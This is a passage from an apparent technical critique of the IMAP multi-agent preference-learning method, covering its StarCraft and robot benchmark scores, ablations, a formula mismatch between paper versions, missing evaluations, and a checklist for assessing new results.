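| Terran, 10 against 10 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
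| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 25.8 | 38.5 | 42.1 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 17.2 |

For the robots, the scores are average episode returns. Higher is better, including on Reacher, where all the scores are negative.

| Robot (agents) | MAPPO | Online-IPL | SL-MAPPO | IMAP, shared | IMAP, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
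| Hopper (3) | 189 | 244 | 296 ± 19 | 296 ± 28 | 361 ± 16 |
| Reacher (2) | −489 | −359 | −358 ± 16 | −317 ± 68 | −182 ± 13 |
| HalfCheetah (6) | 1,824 | 1,778 | 2,479 ± 338 | 3,329 ± 286 | 3,854 ± 359 |
| Swimmer (2) | 16.3 | 23.1 | 29.8 ± 1.2 | 31.9 ± 1.2 | 34.0 ± 1.0 |

The full version of IMAP had the highest average on all 13 tasks. Labels from Qwen-4B raised its win rate further on some of the larger maps, for example from 19.7 to 26.3 per cent on the 10-against-11 Terran map, but made no difference on the 10-against-10 one.

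Five rounds of 32 episodes make 160 test battles per run. If a team's true win rate is 40 per cent, its measured win rate over 160 battles has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, which is larger than most of the reported spreads. Much of the variation between runs therefore probably comes from luck in the test battles, and playing more of them would make the comparison more precise with little extra computation.

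A method can also rank high and still play poorly. IMAP scored 361 on Hopper, less than half of the 808 that behaviour cloning reached in the O-MAPL tests. Behaviour cloning had expert episodes to copy, and the two set-ups may differ in other ways, but IMAP's hopping robot still seems far from competent.

### Which part of IMAP helps

IMAP differs from SL-MAPPO mainly in that it derives the reward from a Q-function and gives each agent its own advantage. The version with a shared advantage lets readers estimate the effect of each difference separately.

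| Task | Gain from the implicit reward | Further gain from local advantages |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, average of nine maps | 8.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 65 |
| Reacher | 41 | 135 |
| HalfCheetah | 849 | 525 |
| Swimmer | 2.05 | 2.09 |

In StarCraft, about four fifths of the total gain came with the implicit reward. That gain was more than two standard errors on eight of the nine maps. Local advantages raised the average on every map, but only by 0.5 to 3.7 points, which was less than two standard errors in each case. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the gains were consistent across maps and averaged 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7.

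Local advantages account for the whole gain on Hopper, about three quarters on Reacher, half on Swimmer and under 40 per cent on HalfCheetah.

The results don't show a greater benefit from local advantages in larger teams, although the usual argument for them is that they remove noise from teammates, which should matter more as teams grow. In StarCraft, local advantages added 1.9 points on average with five agents and 1.8 to 2.1 with ten. In the robot tasks, they accounted for a larger share of the gain with Reacher's two agents than with HalfCheetah's six. A possible reason in StarCraft is that units often help by setting up a teammate's success. IMAP's local advantages undercount this help, which could cancel some of the benefit of less noise, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

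The differences in either column of the table can't be attributed to a single cause. Bui and colleagues point out that each method learns from episodes it collected itself. A team that starts winning earlier also gets more pairs of episodes with one win and one loss, so its reward model improves faster and a small early lead can grow.

The two versions of IMAP may also explore to different degrees. In the revised paper, the full version multiplies each agent's local advantage by its mixing weight before passing it to the actor, and the weights add up to 1. With ten equally weighted agents, this multiplies the reward part of each actor's objective by 0.1 but leaves the bonus for randomness at full size. The version with a shared advantage doesn't apply this weight. Unless the local advantages are large enough to compensate, the full version puts relatively more emphasis on exploration, which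 alone could change its scores.

### Different formulas, identical scores

The revision fixes several problems discussed in earlier sections. Its mixing weights can't be negative, its V-functions are zero after the episode ends, and it discards tied pairs. It also replaces the loosely specified regulariser with a squared penalty on the team's reward. In the local advantage, the original paper divides the critic's term by the agent's weight, whereas the revision multiplies the whole advantage by the weight instead.

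Yet the scores match to two decimal places, and Bui and colleagues describe the local version in the new tables as the original configuration. The two formulas give different updates, so they can't both describe the code that produced these scores. Anyone who reimplements IMAP from either paper may get different results and would need to check the formula against the original code.

The revision derives an exact expression for the difference between the sum of the agents' local gradients and the team's gradient, replacing an earlier claim that the two are equal. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference is zero if each agent's V-function matches the average Q-value under its current policy, up to a constant that is the same in every state. IMAP's training doesn't ensure this match, because it fits the team's V-function to a smoothed maximum over stored actions. The reported runs also use $\lambda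 = 0.95$ rather than 1.

The new formula doesn't solve the problem of indirect help either. For the door team, it gives the same credits as the corrected sum in the earlier example, so agent 1 still gets almost no credit for opening the door.

### Evidence besides the main scores

The revision adds the missing comparison with return regression on three battles in SMAClite, where the learner receives the episode's total score at the end. The baselines include AREL, STAS and TAR², a 2025 method from Kapoor and colleagues that also divides the return over time steps and agents. IMAP had the highest average on two of the battles and beat AREL on all three, but TAR² came first on *3s5z*, so IMAP doesn't always beat regression. Three battles are too few to show when regression is the better choice, and the episode scores are graded, which could favour it.

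Bui and colleagues also tested how well the learned team rewards rank pairs of episodes not used in training. On Hopper, IMAP's reward was higher for the better episode in 89.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 81.2 per cent for the explicit reward network. IMAP's reward was also more accurate on the other two tasks they measured, with three training runs each. This comparison is cleaner than the win rates in one respect, because both rewards are tested on the same pairs.

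But better ranking didn't lead to better play on Hopper. With a shared advantage, the two rewards produced almost identical returns, 296.48 and 296.45. A reward that ranks whole episodes well may still assign credit to unhelpful steps.

IMAP's predicted probabilities are less accurate than its rankings. Bui and colleagues report an average negative log-likelihood of 0.517 for IMAP's reward on Hopper. Lower is better, and guessing 50 per cent for every pair scores 0.693. A model that was right 89.1 per cent of the time and gave that probability to each of its choices would score 0.34. The penalty on large rewards may be keeping IMAP's probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

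Bui and colleagues also studied credit among agents directly, using a small relay task in which two agents make four decisions and get a single verdict at the end. They froze ten trained models and shifted value from one agent to the other without changing the team's reward, the policies or the critic. Shifting the Q-functions alone changed the direction of the actors' updates by 0.115 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.006 when the Q-functions and V-functions were shifted together.

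The experiment confirms that an arbitrary split can affect what the agents learn, even though it can't be detected from the team's reward. But the 19-to-1 ratio between the two effects follows from the algebra at $\lambda = 0.95$, so the experiment mainly checks that the code matches the formula. It doesn't compare the local rewards with each agent's actual contribution, or show that the resulting policies are better.

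### What the tests leave out

No human judged any of the episodes. O-MAPL needs 2,000 comparisons for each StarCraft map, and at two minutes per comparison, one map would take a person about 67 hours. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that O-MAPL needs a lot of preference data and that this is a particular problem with human feedback. The main results use one dataset size for StarCraft and one for the robots, so they don't show how performance changes with fewer comparisons. Human labels would also be less consistent than the rule's, because people get tired, change their standards and disagree with each other.

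The main experiments also don't include the rerun test of individual actions described earlier, although it is possible in principle because StarCraft and MuJoCo both run in simulation. Higher win rates with local advantages are only indirect evidence, because a change in exploration could also cause them.

IMAP's main tables also lack a MAPPO team trained on the usual dense reward under the same conditions, so it is hard to tell how much IMAP recovers of the performance lost to sparse feedback. Beating a baseline that never wins shows only that the learned reward is useful.

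Tests by outside groups can change how well a method appears to work, and this happened to MAPT when Kou and colleagues often got poor results with its reward. The MAGPIE paper by Mu and colleagues cites O-MAPL but doesn't provide such a test of it, because its experiments used other tasks.

### Checklist for a new result

- **What information did the labels contain?** A script that knows which agents are experts, or a prompt that lists every unit's health, gives the learner more than a win or a loss. The baselines should get the same information.
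- **Is there a simple baseline and a strong one?** Copying the preferred episodes shows how much the data alone achieves. Training on the true dense reward shows how much room is left.
- **How many things changed at once?** If a new method changes the reward model, the regulariser and the policy update together, its score doesn't show which change helped.
- **What does the ± measure?** It may refer to training runs, test rounds or small groups of episodes. Only variation between training runs shows whether the result would hold if somebody trained the agents again.
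- **Did anyone test the credit itself?** Accuracy on held-out pairs tests the team's reward. Testing an agent's share requires episodes in which only that agent acts differently.
- **Does the code match the paper?** Small differences in how a method weights advantages or treats ties and final steps can change what the agents learn.
- **Who ran the baselines?** Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so a baseline score well below the one in its original paper calls for an explanation.
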